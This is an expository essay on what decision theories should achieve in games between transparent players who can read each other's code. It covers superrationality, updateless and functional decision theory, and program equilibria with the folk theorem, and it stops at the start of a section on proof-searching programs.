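# What a decision theory should achieve in arbitrary games between transparent players

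## Games, transparent players and the question

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Game theory covers cases where the result depends on the choices of several agents, each with its own goals. In *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, Vanessa Kosoy (2015) raised a question that belongs to both fields: what should good decision makers achieve in a game when they can read one another's reasoning before they act? Many decision theorists think such players should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There is no agreed answer for games in general, and the question is hardest when the players' positions are unequal.

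### Games and their outcomes

A game in normal form consists of a list of players, the moves open to each of them (their strategies), and a payoff to every player for every combination of moves. Nobody sees another player's move before choosing. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, and they include everything the player cares about. If Row is fond of Column, Row's payoffs already reflect that, so appealing to the fondness does not solve the problems below. Players may also randomise by giving each move a probability. They then compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by those probabilities.

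In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, confessing as defecting. With Row's payoff first in each pair, the game might look like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

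If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by one unit either way, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Column because the game is symmetric.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one here. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other can raise theirs from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

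An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one player and worse for none. Mutual defection is inefficient, since both players prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1). The other three outcomes are all efficient, including the lopsided (3, 0). Every alternative to (3, 0) gives Row less.

If the players can toss a shared coin and act on the result, the feasible payoffs also include averages of those in the table. Suppose a lone defector got 5 instead of 3. Tossing the coin to decide who defects would then give each player 2.5 on average, so mutual cooperation at (2, 2) would no longer be efficient. According to Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mutual cooperation stays efficient in a symmetric game as long as its reward is at least the average of what the lone defector and the lone cooperator get. With the table's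 actual payoffs that average is 1.5, so (2, 2) remains efficient.

A player's security level is the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do. Row can guarantee 1 by defecting but only 0 by cooperating. Mixing the two does not help, because against a defector any probability of cooperating lowers Row's average. The security levels are therefore (1, 1). An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their security level. The outcome (2, 2) is both efficient and individually rational. The outcome (3, 0) is efficient but not individually rational, because Column could have guaranteed 1.

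Every Nash equilibrium is individually rational, because a player getting less than their security level could switch to a strategy that guarantees it. But an equilibrium can be inefficient, and this worried people from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with an inefficient equilibrium a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they seem to have been interested in such games because they saw a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. In comments he sent them, John Nash pointed out that people's failure to defect in every round of a long series does not show that defecting in a single play would be irrational.

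### Transparent players and three decision theories

A transparent player is one whose program or reasoning the others can read before they act. In Kosoy's version, each player knows the other's source code. In ordinary game theory, the players know the game and one another's preferences, and know that everyone is rational, but they do not know the procedure their opponent uses to choose. Knowing that procedure is also different from seeing the opponent's move, because the move may depend on what the opponent finds in the player's own program. For example, Column's program might cooperate only if Row's program would cooperate in return, and Row's program might contain a similar condition.

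How a player should use such knowledge depends on the player's decision theory. A player who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act does not cause. A player who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also treats the act as evidence, weighing each outcome by its probability given that the player performs the act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. A follower of CDT assigns a probability q to the twin cooperating, and q is the same whatever the follower does, because neither twin can affect the other. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 2q + 1, so defecting is better for every q. A follower of EDT uses the probability r that the twin's choice matches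 their own. Cooperating is worth 2r and defecting 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better when r is above 3/4. Causal theorists reply that cooperating is evidence of a good result but does not cause it.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), a player picks the policy that looks best before any observation, then follows it. Wei Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* and applied it to Counterfactual Mugging. In this problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. Followers of CDT and EDT both refuse to pay, although, as the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. A follower of UDT pays, because before the toss the policy of paying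 was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

In Dai's design, the player also considers the logical consequences of its choice. If another program always gives the same output as the player's own, then the player determines both outputs by choosing its own. This is the natural way for two copies of the same player to reach cooperation, but it is much less clear what happens when the two programs, or the two positions, differ. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes UDT as a theory for a single player, who treats everyone else as machinery and works out its behaviour from the source code.

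UDT itself is also incomplete. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote two versions of it in symbols, but Dai had assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates what would follow logically from each choice. Dai called handling uncertainty about these consequences an open problem. Kosoy said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had yet fully formalised UDT. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study several versions of it side by side.

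### What a desideratum is

A desideratum here is a statement of what outcomes a decision theory should produce, made before and independently of any algorithm for producing them. An example is that two transparent players who both follow the theory should end at (2, 2) in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which leaves open how they get there.

This definition separates three questions: which outcome is right, which algorithm reaches it, and whether any real agent, with limited time and memory, could run that algorithm or something close to it. The algorithm might, for example, search for a proof that the other player will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one. Kosoy takes the questions roughly in this order. She defines a type of equilibrium as the target, suggests a decision theory that would reach it, and hopes to build that theory from "optimal predictors", a formal tool for making good estimates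 under limited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, focus more on the algorithm and its feasibility. They argue that the two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal procedure that artificial systems could approximate.

The main reason to begin with the outcome is that otherwise we can't tell whether an algorithm has succeeded. If two programs play an unequal game and reach a result that favours Row, we need a prior standard to judge whether they reasoned well or Column's programmer made a mistake.

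Not everybody accepts that outcomes are the right test. The classic dispute concerns Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a visible thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Those who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the problem rewards irrationality and that taking both boxes is still rational. Someone who finds that answer convincing will probably see little point in a desideratum about outcomes. By contrast, Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants to judge a theory by how well its followers fare, but denies that EDT's winnings in Newcomb's problem vindicate it,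 because that success does not carry over to other problems.

A single agent fares better the more expected utility it gets. With two players, this standard doesn't settle which outcome a theory should achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's best outcome is (3, 0) and Column's is (0, 3), and a theory meant for both players cannot deliver both outcomes. We need a further principle to define success when followers of the same theory meet and want different things.

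### The question as Kosoy put it

Kosoy's post, dated 4 November 2015, starts from the common assumption that two agents with the correct decision theory would cooperate in a transparent Prisoner's Dilemma. She traces this idea to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the rule that players who reason alike will choose alike. She writes that one could argue that sufficiently similar followers of UDT would cooperate, but not rigorously, because there was no agreed formal version of UDT, and that one could prove cooperation for certain players who act on proofs about each other.

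Kosoy wrote that beyond that game, it was "not presently clear what is the correct desideratum for decision theory in arbitrary games", especially asymmetric ones. She proposed a candidate, the metathreat equilibrium, in what she described as an informal summary of ideas that needed more work. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later post that expands a draft of hers, proposes a learning algorithm that arguably leads to Pareto-optimal results, though in games that the players repeat many times.

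### What to ask of an answer

Here are six things one might reasonably want from a desideratum for arbitrary games.

- It exists for every game. Nash equilibrium has this property for all finite games, provided the players may randomise. A proposal by Fourny (2017), which extends superrationality to games that are not symmetric, does not: in some games it yields no outcome at all.
- It is unique. If the desideratum permits several outcomes, the players must still settle on one, and two players who aim at different permitted outcomes may reach neither. This is the problem of equilibrium selection.
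- It is Pareto-efficient. Players clever enough to read each other's programs should not end at (1, 1) when (2, 2) was available. Kosoy left open whether her own candidate always meets this demand.
- It gives each player at least the security level. Otherwise somebody would do better to ignore the theory and take the guaranteed payoff.
- It does not depend on the units of utility.
- It covers play against those who follow some other theory, or none. "Both cooperate" is no help to a player who has just read the opponent's program and found that it always defects.

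Utilities have no natural scale, so multiplying all of Row's payoffs by ten leaves Row's preferences unchanged, including preferences over gambles. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule "choose the outcome with the largest total payoff" selects mutual cooperation, with a total of 4. After the multiplication, mutual cooperation totals 22 and the outcome where only Row defects totals 30, so the rule now selects that outcome instead. Fixing the rule would require a way to compare a unit of Row's utility with a unit of Column's, which is a substantial assumption that the description of a game does not supply. A desideratum may still go beyond rankings and compare the sizes of a single player's gains and losses.

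Some of these demands are easy to combine. If shared coin tosses are allowed, every finite game has an outcome that is both efficient and individually rational. We can find one by starting from any Nash equilibrium, which already gives the players at least their security levels, and improving it for one player without hurting any other until no such improvement remains. But there are usually many such outcomes, and the players disagree about which they prefer.

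### Two unequal games

Two small games will serve as tests for the proposals. The first is an unequal Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | -1, 3 |
| Row defects | 6, -1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting dominates for both players. Row gets 6 instead of 2 if Column cooperates, and 0 instead of -1 if Column defects. For Column the comparisons are 3 against 2 and 0 against -1. The game is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes for asymmetric games, showing this doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Row has the stronger temptation, gaining 4 by defecting on a cooperator while Column gains only 1, relative to what each would lose by cooperating alone instead of together (3 in both cases).

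Each player can guarantee 0 by defecting. Randomising can't raise this guarantee, because cooperating with probability p against a defector gives an average of -p, so the security levels are (0, 0) with or without it. Mutual cooperation is individually rational, and it is efficient even if the players share a coin. The encyclopedia's test for unequal games requires that the product of the two gains from defecting on a cooperator (4 × 1 = 4) not exceed the product of the two losses from being the lone cooperator (3 × 3 = 9).

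The second is the unequal meeting game. Row and Column want to meet at one of two places, A or B. Row strongly prefers A, and Column prefers B.

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | -1, -1 | 1, 2 |

Here neither move dominates, since each player wants to go where the other goes. Meeting at A and meeting at B are both Nash equilibria, and both are efficient. The worst result is for each player to go alone to the other's favourite place.

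Without random strategies, the security levels are (0, 0), since Row can guarantee 0 by choosing A and Column can guarantee 0 by choosing B. Random strategies raise them to (2/3, 1/2). If Row chooses A with probability p, Row's average payoff is 5p − 1 when Column chooses A and 1 − p when Column chooses B. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, which guarantees Row an average of 2/3. If Column chooses A with probability q, Column's average payoffs against Row's two choices are q and 2 − 3q. These are equal at q = 1/2, which guarantees Column an average of 1/2.

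Between transparent players, the higher guarantees hold only if the opponent can read the probabilities but not the result of the toss. If a program gets its "random" choice from a fixed calculation, an opponent with the code can run that calculation first and learn the result, so the program's guarantee falls back to 0.

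## Why the Prisoner's Dilemma does not settle the question

### Hofstadter's argument

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, asked twenty friends to play a Prisoner's Dilemma by telephone. Without consulting the others, each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice was their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter argues in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), which reprints the column, that reason required them all to cooperate.

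His argument starts from the premise that everyone who follows a valid argument must accept its conclusion. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So if reasoning alone settles what to do in the game, all good reasoners will give the same answer. This rules out outcomes in which some cooperate and others defect, leaving only "all C" and "all D", which are the diagonal cells in a table for two players. Each player prefers the $57 from "all C" to the $19 from "all D", so each cooperates.

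None of this requires one player's choice to affect another's. Hofstadter imagines the other answers already lying in sealed envelopes on the player's desk. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her belief about what the other children wrote, but not what they wrote. In the same way, a player who works out that cooperating is right also learns what the other good reasoners answered.

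The argument requires players to be rational, to rely on the others being rational, to rely on the others relying on this, and so on without end. Hofstadter calls people in this relationship superrational. His friends were not superrational, since fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that everyone thought as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objects that Buresh used his own inclinations to estimate the others' but forgot that they could do the final calculation too. Still, Buresh did better by defecting than he would have by cooperating, and the superrational argument gives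 no reason to cooperate to a player who knows that the others are not superrational.

### What the argument uses

Hofstadter's friends all received the same letter and faced the same payoffs. He says the players will recognise "a symmetric situation", and his argument for cooperating depends on that symmetry. In a game where the players' positions differ, they can reason in the same way and still choose differently, just as two children using the same arithmetic get different answers to different sums.

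Suppose two transparent players run the same program, which takes a description of the game and the player's role, Row or Column, and returns an action. For a given game, the program is then a rule that assigns an action to each role. If the program doesn't randomise and each player has two moves, there are four possible rules: both cooperate, both defect, only Row defects, or only Column defects. These cover all four cells of the payoff table, so knowing that the players run the same program doesn't rule out any outcome.

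The copies are guaranteed to choose the same action (or the same probabilities) only when they receive the same input. Symmetric payoffs do not ensure this. If one copy's input contains the label "player 1" and the other's "player 2", the program can make player 1 cooperate and player 2 defect.

UDT 1.1, as McAllister writes it, chooses a rule that maps every input to an output.

In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing unless a simulation of it that sees the opposite result makes the same choice. UDT 1.0 evaluates each action separately, so it can choose $10 if its prior leads it to expect the simulation to do the same. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing whole mappings from observations to actions, and takes $20 in both cases.

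That works because the agent and its simulation want the same thing. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the best mapping depends on whose utility we maximise. If we maximise Row's, only Row defects and the payoffs are (6, -1), whereas if we maximise Column's, only Column defects and the payoffs are (-1, 3). The copies share a rule, but nothing so far determines which rule it is.

### Symmetric games already strain the argument

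In one symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players cooperate independently with the same probability p, each expects 2p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², or 1 + 3p − 2p². This is largest at p = 3/4, where each expects 2.125. Cooperating for certain gives each only 2, so even players who must use the same strategy do better by randomizing. Hofstadter did this calculation for his own payoffs and got 1 + 3p − p², which is largest at p = 1. He left a version with a stronger temptation to defect as an exercise for the reader.

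The players do better still, averaging 2.5 each, if they use a shared coin to decide who defects. They never take the same action under this plan. The coin gives them different roles, which the game itself did not, and both follow the same rule for what to do in each role. Requiring the players to act alike would exclude this plan, but requiring them only to follow the same rule would allow every plan.

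Hofstadter's own Platonia dilemma has the same feature. Each of twenty people may send a telegram. If exactly one person does, that person wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins. His solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38% of the time, so each player's chance of winning is a little under 2%. If a shared device picked one sender at random, each player's chance would be 5%.

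People objected that a player whose die comes up wrong might as well send the telegram anyway, and Hofstadter replied that someone who would do so never really decided to abide by the die. The loser of the shared coin toss needs the same resolve, because they must cooperate and get 0 when defecting would guarantee 1. UDT requires similar resolve from the player who loses the toss in Counterfactual Mugging.

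In some games, both players do worse by acting alike. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, imagines perfect duplicates in identical surroundings. Each gets 2 if they choose different options, 0 if both take option 1, and 1 if both take option 2. Both would like to differ, but they know they won't. If the players were labelled Row and Column, the program could give option 1 to Row and option 2 to Column, and neither copy would object. Labels don't solve the problem in the unequal games, where the players prefer different rules.

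### Superrationality as a formal definition

*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) turns Hofstadter's idea into a definition for games in which all players have the same actions. An action is "superrationally justifiable" if every player does at least as well when everyone chooses it as when everyone chooses any other action. In a superrational profile, everyone chooses the same justifiable action. If several actions qualify, the players still have to settle on one.

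Tohmé and Viglizzo then narrow the definition to symmetric games, because in other games an action with the same name can have very different consequences for different players. When all players in a symmetric game choose the same action, they get the same payoff, so a common action that is best for one player is best for all of them. A superrational profile therefore always exists in symmetric games, and Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that one also exists when the players may randomise.

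In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the broader definition gives (2, 2) as long as the players don't randomise. If they may randomise and both cooperate with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 5p − 3p² and Column's is 2p. Row does best at p = 5/6 and Column at p = 1, so there is no superrational profile. The unequal meeting game has no superrational profile even without randomising, because Row would rather they both chose A and Column would rather they both chose B.

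The verdict also depends on what we call the moves. In the meeting game, we could rename them "own favourite" and "other's favourite". The players then end up apart if they both choose the same move, with payoffs of (0, 0) for "own favourite" and (-1, -1) for "other's favourite". The definition now selects (0, 0), although the places and payoffs are the same as before.

Tohmé and Viglizzo use the Battle of the Sexes as an example of a game with no superrational profile. One player prefers boxing and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the player who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. For randomised strategies, Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3 as the two players' best probabilities of choosing boxing, but these are the worst ones, and the best are 1 and 0. The players disagree either way, so the game still has no superrational profile.

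However, this game is symmetric once the moves are renamed as above. It has a superrational profile in which each player picks their own favourite with probability 1/2 and expects a payoff of 0.75. If they used a shared coin to choose the same event for both, each would expect 1.5. But no change of names or units makes either of the two unequal test games symmetric.

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, according to the forum LessWrong's entry on the idea. The entry infers from his examples that players should reason as if they controlled the other player's policy, but only in symmetric games. Fourny's extension does not require shared actions.

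The same gap came up in an early online discussion of decision theory. One participant claimed that people working on these theories knew how to build agents that cooperate and divide the gains fairly in only two cases. In games where players can transfer utility to each other like money, the agents could use the Shapley value, a formula that gives each player a share based on what they add to the groups they might join. In symmetric games, the agents could play the best symmetric correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random device assigns each player an action, and no player gains by deviating while the others comply.

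A second participant objected that unequal games also have correlated equilibria. The first agreed, and asked which equilibrium two agents with the same good theory should play. The agents must play something when they meet, so a complete theory would need a convention for choosing an equilibrium, and the first participant knew of none.

In the unequal meeting game, a shared coin that sends both players to A with probability t, and otherwise to B, gives payoffs of (1 + 3t, 2 − t). Every value of t gives a correlated equilibrium, but Row prefers t = 1 and Column prefers t = 0. In the Battle of the Sexes, a fair coin stands out because it treats interchangeable players alike. A fair coin in the unequal game would give payoffs of (2.5, 1.5), but the players are not interchangeable there, so choosing it would need a justification other than symmetry.

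### Choosing a rule before knowing one's role

A natural way to restore the symmetry is to have the players choose a rule as if they did not yet know their roles and had an equal chance of either. Each then wants the rule with the highest average payoff across the two roles. This average is the same for both players, so the conflict disappears. UDT 1.1 would reason this way if it learned its role by observation and gave each role a prior probability of 1/2.

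Here is the result for the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. The last column repeats the calculation with Column's payoffs multiplied by two, which leaves Column's preferences as they were:

| Rule | Payoffs (Row, Column) | Average | Average with Column's units doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only Row defects | 6, -1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only Column defects | -1, 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

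With the original units, the best rule is for Row to defect and Column to cooperate, which leaves Column with -1, less than the 0 that defecting would have guaranteed. After the doubling, the best rule is mutual cooperation. Any multiplier below 4/3 gives the first result, any between 4/3 and 3 gives mutual cooperation, and any above 3 makes Column the lone defector. Since the description of a game does not fix the units, the method by itself does not select an outcome. The meeting game has the same problem, because the players go to A if the multiplier is below 3 and to B if it is above 3. Bargaining theory has solutions that do not depend on units.

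Requiring that each player get at least their security level does not help much. If the players have a shared coin, they can mix mutual cooperation with the outcome where only Row defects. In the original units, the best mix for Row that still gives Column 0 uses the second outcome two thirds of the time. Row then expects about 4.67 and Column exactly 0, so Column would do as well by ignoring the theory and defecting.

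It is also unclear why Column should accept the exercise. In Counterfactual Mugging, a coin really was tossed, and the player who pays could have won instead. Here there was no coin toss, and if Column has always been Column and knew it from the start, Column could never have expected to enjoy Row's good fortune.

Abram Demski raises a further objection in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Choosing before one knows one's role resembles choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", which some moral theories use to make people choose impartially. Demski asks how several players can know that they are behind the same veil. A single agent can coordinate with itself this way because all its instances start from one prior, but separate agents may start from different priors. A player who checks the other's prior is no longer choosing from behind the veil.

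A small disagreement of this kind can stop the players from coordinating. Suppose Row's prior gives each role probability 1/2, while Column's gives probability 1/5 to being Row and 4/5 to being Column. In the original units, Row prefers the rule where only Row defects, and Column prefers the rule where only Column defects. Each follows their preferred rule, so both defect and the payoffs are (0, 0). With the same priors in the meeting game, Row goes to A and Column goes to B, and the payoffs are again (0, 0).

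Demski grants that people often have similar priors in practice, because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. But that similarity comes from experience, which the veil is supposed to exclude. His objection is weaker for exact copies, who do share a prior, but even for them the choice of units determines the outcome.

### Are payoffs the right measure?

Causal decision theorists would already object to this discussion at the symmetric game. David Lewis, who helped develop causal decision theory, argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma between similar players is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. The other player's choice takes the place of the closed box, so Lewis, who would take both boxes, would also defect.

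In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends this view against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows FDT asks what would happen if FDT itself recommended each option, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, FDT recommends cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT partly by arguing that its followers do better than followers of CDT.

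Schwarz answers that whether FDT does better depends on how one measures success. Suppose a reliable predictor has filled two transparent boxes, one with $1,000 and the other with $1,000,000 because it predicted that the player would leave the $1,000 behind. A player who now sees both sums gets more by taking both. FDT's followers come out ahead only if we also count their better chance of finding the million there. In the original Newcomb problem, as Schwarz describes it, the predictor gives agents who take one box a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and agents who take both a choice between nothing and $1,000. Someone could just as well punish followers of FDT by offering them worse choices. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, but Schwarz knows of no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always wins.

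He also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make a man's life worse. The man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so FDT tells him to have children.

In January 2019, a commenter argued to Schwarz that the situations in which followers of CDT do better than followers of FDT cannot occur if the predictor is infallible, and are rare if it is merely reliable. Schwarz answered that he had a merely reliable predictor in mind. He accepted that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. He preferred to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them,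 though he said he could not prove that this test was better.

I think neither side can make the other concede here, and the question about games may not require it. Whether defecting against a twin is rational is a separate question from what outcomes a well-designed player should reach. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how the agent's dispositions affect the problems it faces. He would still build an agent that follows CDT, but one that cares about other people. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, staying silent is better than confessing when the other stays silent, and equally good when the other confesses.

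However, this solution changes the game by changing the payoffs. It also works poorly in unequal games. If Row and Column in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma each gave the other's payoff the same weight as their own, both would want the highest total, which is 5 and occurs when only Row defects. They would therefore arrive at (6, -1). This is the same outcome as behind the veil, and it also depends on the units used to measure payoffs.

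Transparency can also give a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate without changing anybody's payoffs. Transparent players can see one another's reasoning, unlike Hofstadter's friends, so one player's choice of program can affect what the other does.

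## Programs that read each other can sustain almost any outcome

### The program game

One way to model transparent players is to let each choose a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move in the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs where neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. The proposed desideratum is that transparent players should be in program equilibrium.

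Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard studied this setting in the 1980s, and Ariel Rubinstein covered it in a 1998 book. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) reports that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all presented essentially the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the paper calls CliqueBot. It cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

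CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text to compare with the opponent's. Programmers can provide one by storing a template from which the program rebuilds its full text, so the text doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) report in *Program equilibrium* that Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given a program identical to itself, and "Different Program" otherwise.

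In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, two CliqueBots cooperate. If Row submits a program with any other code, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1. So even a follower of CDT would submit CliqueBot if Column did.

However, two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. So are two copies of a program that cooperates with its copies with some probability p and defects against every other program. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + p, and a player who submits a different program gets at most 1. So even in the symmetric game, every symmetric payoff from 1 to 2 can be sustained in equilibrium.

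### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem after a similar result about repeated games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a version in which a combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and the players can produce it by randomising independently.

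The proof for two players is short. Pick a target, meaning one strategy for Row and one for Column, possibly random, that together give each player at least their security level with random strategies allowed. Then write a single program that takes its role as an input and follows two rules:

- If the other program's code is identical, play this role's part of the target.
- Otherwise, play the strategy that makes the other player's best possible payoff as low as possible.

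If both players submit this program, they get the target. If Column submits something else, Row's program punishes Column. In a two-player game with random strategies, the most Column can then get is its security level, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem. The target gives Column at least that much, so Column gains nothing by switching. The same argument applies to Row.

Conversely, no program equilibrium can give a player less than their security level, for the same reason that no ordinary Nash equilibrium can.

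In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which holds the other player to 0. In the unequal meeting game, the punisher has to randomize. Row holds Column to 1/2 by choosing A with probability 3/4, since Column then averages 1/2 at either place. Column holds Row to 2/3 by choosing A with probability 1/6. A punisher who had to commit to one place could hold the other player to no less than 1. For example, Row's harshest choice would be to always go to A, and Column could get 1 by going there too.

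Tennenholtz's theorem covers players who randomise separately. Its programs have no loops, so they always finish, according to Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008). Fortnow allows more general programs and instead reduces a player's payoff the longer their program runs.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the result to correlated play, such as choosing actions based on a shared coin flip. It models commitments that depend on the other player's commitments, and shows that equilibria can attain every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs in a two-person game.

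Kalai and colleagues use jointly controlled lotteries where they need random play. In the simplest case, each player picks 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and the plan depends on whether the picks match. As long as one player's coin is fair, the picks match half the time whatever the other player does. Neither can bias the result alone, so the players don't need an outside party to toss the coin.

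An earlier version of their paper was titled *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*. That title overstates the theorem, in which the equilibria include inefficient outcomes as well as efficient ones.

### The outcomes left in the two unequal games

For the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs that program equilibria can sustain fill a region with four corners:

| Payoffs (Row, Column) | How the players produce them |
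|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Both defect |
| 0, 8/3 | Row cooperates, and Column cooperates with probability 1/3 |
| 2, 2 | Both cooperate |
| 14/3, 0 | Column cooperates, and Row cooperates with probability 1/3 |

The efficient outcomes lie on two line segments, one from (0, 8/3) to (2, 2) and the other from (2, 2) to (14/3, 0). Each outcome gives both players at least their security level of 0, so the theorem covers them all. The players don't need a shared coin to reach these outcomes, because along each segment one player always cooperates and only the other randomises.

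The region also contains outcomes that hardly improve on mutual defection. Suppose both programs use a shared coin to cooperate one time in a hundred, and otherwise defect. Each player's expected payoff is 0.02. Neither can gain by switching programs, because the punishment would reduce their payoff to 0.

For the unequal meeting game, the region has five corners:

| Payoffs (Row, Column) | How the players produce them |
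|---|---|
| 2/3, 1/2 | Row chooses A with probability 3/4, Column with probability 1/6 |
| 2/3, 3/2 | Row chooses B, and Column chooses A with probability 1/6 |
| 1, 2 | Both choose B |
| 4, 1 | Both choose A |
| 11/4, 1/2 | Column chooses A, and Row chooses A with probability 3/4 |

The efficient outcomes lie on the line from (1, 2) to (4, 1), and the security levels exclude none of them. Choosing between A and B with a shared fair coin gives (2.5, 1.5), whereas two separate fair coins give (1, 1/2), because the players miss each other half the time. No pair of independent random strategies gives both players more than 1, which is what each gets at the meeting place they like less. The players need a common source of randomness to reach a compromise that improves on this for both.

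If both players punish at once, they get the payoffs at the worst corner, (2/3, 1/2). This can easily happen by accident. Suppose Row's programmer writes an exact-copy program with A as its target, and Column's programmer writes one with B. The two texts differ, so both programs punish, and both players do worse than they would at A or B. Either player could do better by switching to the other's program, but if both switch at once, the programs again fail to match.

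In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the same kind of clash can be an equilibrium. Suppose Row chooses a program that targets the payoffs (14/3, 0) and Column chooses one that targets (0, 8/3). The codes don't match, so both programs defect and both players get 0. Neither player gains by switching to the other's program, because they would still get 0.

Program equilibrium is too weak to be the answer, though it meets several of the demands one might make of a desideratum. If programs can randomise, every finite game has a program equilibrium. It respects the security levels and does not depend on the units of utility. But it excludes little more than the outcomes that a player could improve on by ignoring the other's code. Requiring efficiency as well would remove (0.02, 0.02) but leave every division between (0, 8/3) and (14/3, 0), and the players disagree about which of those is best.

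### Programs that look for a proof

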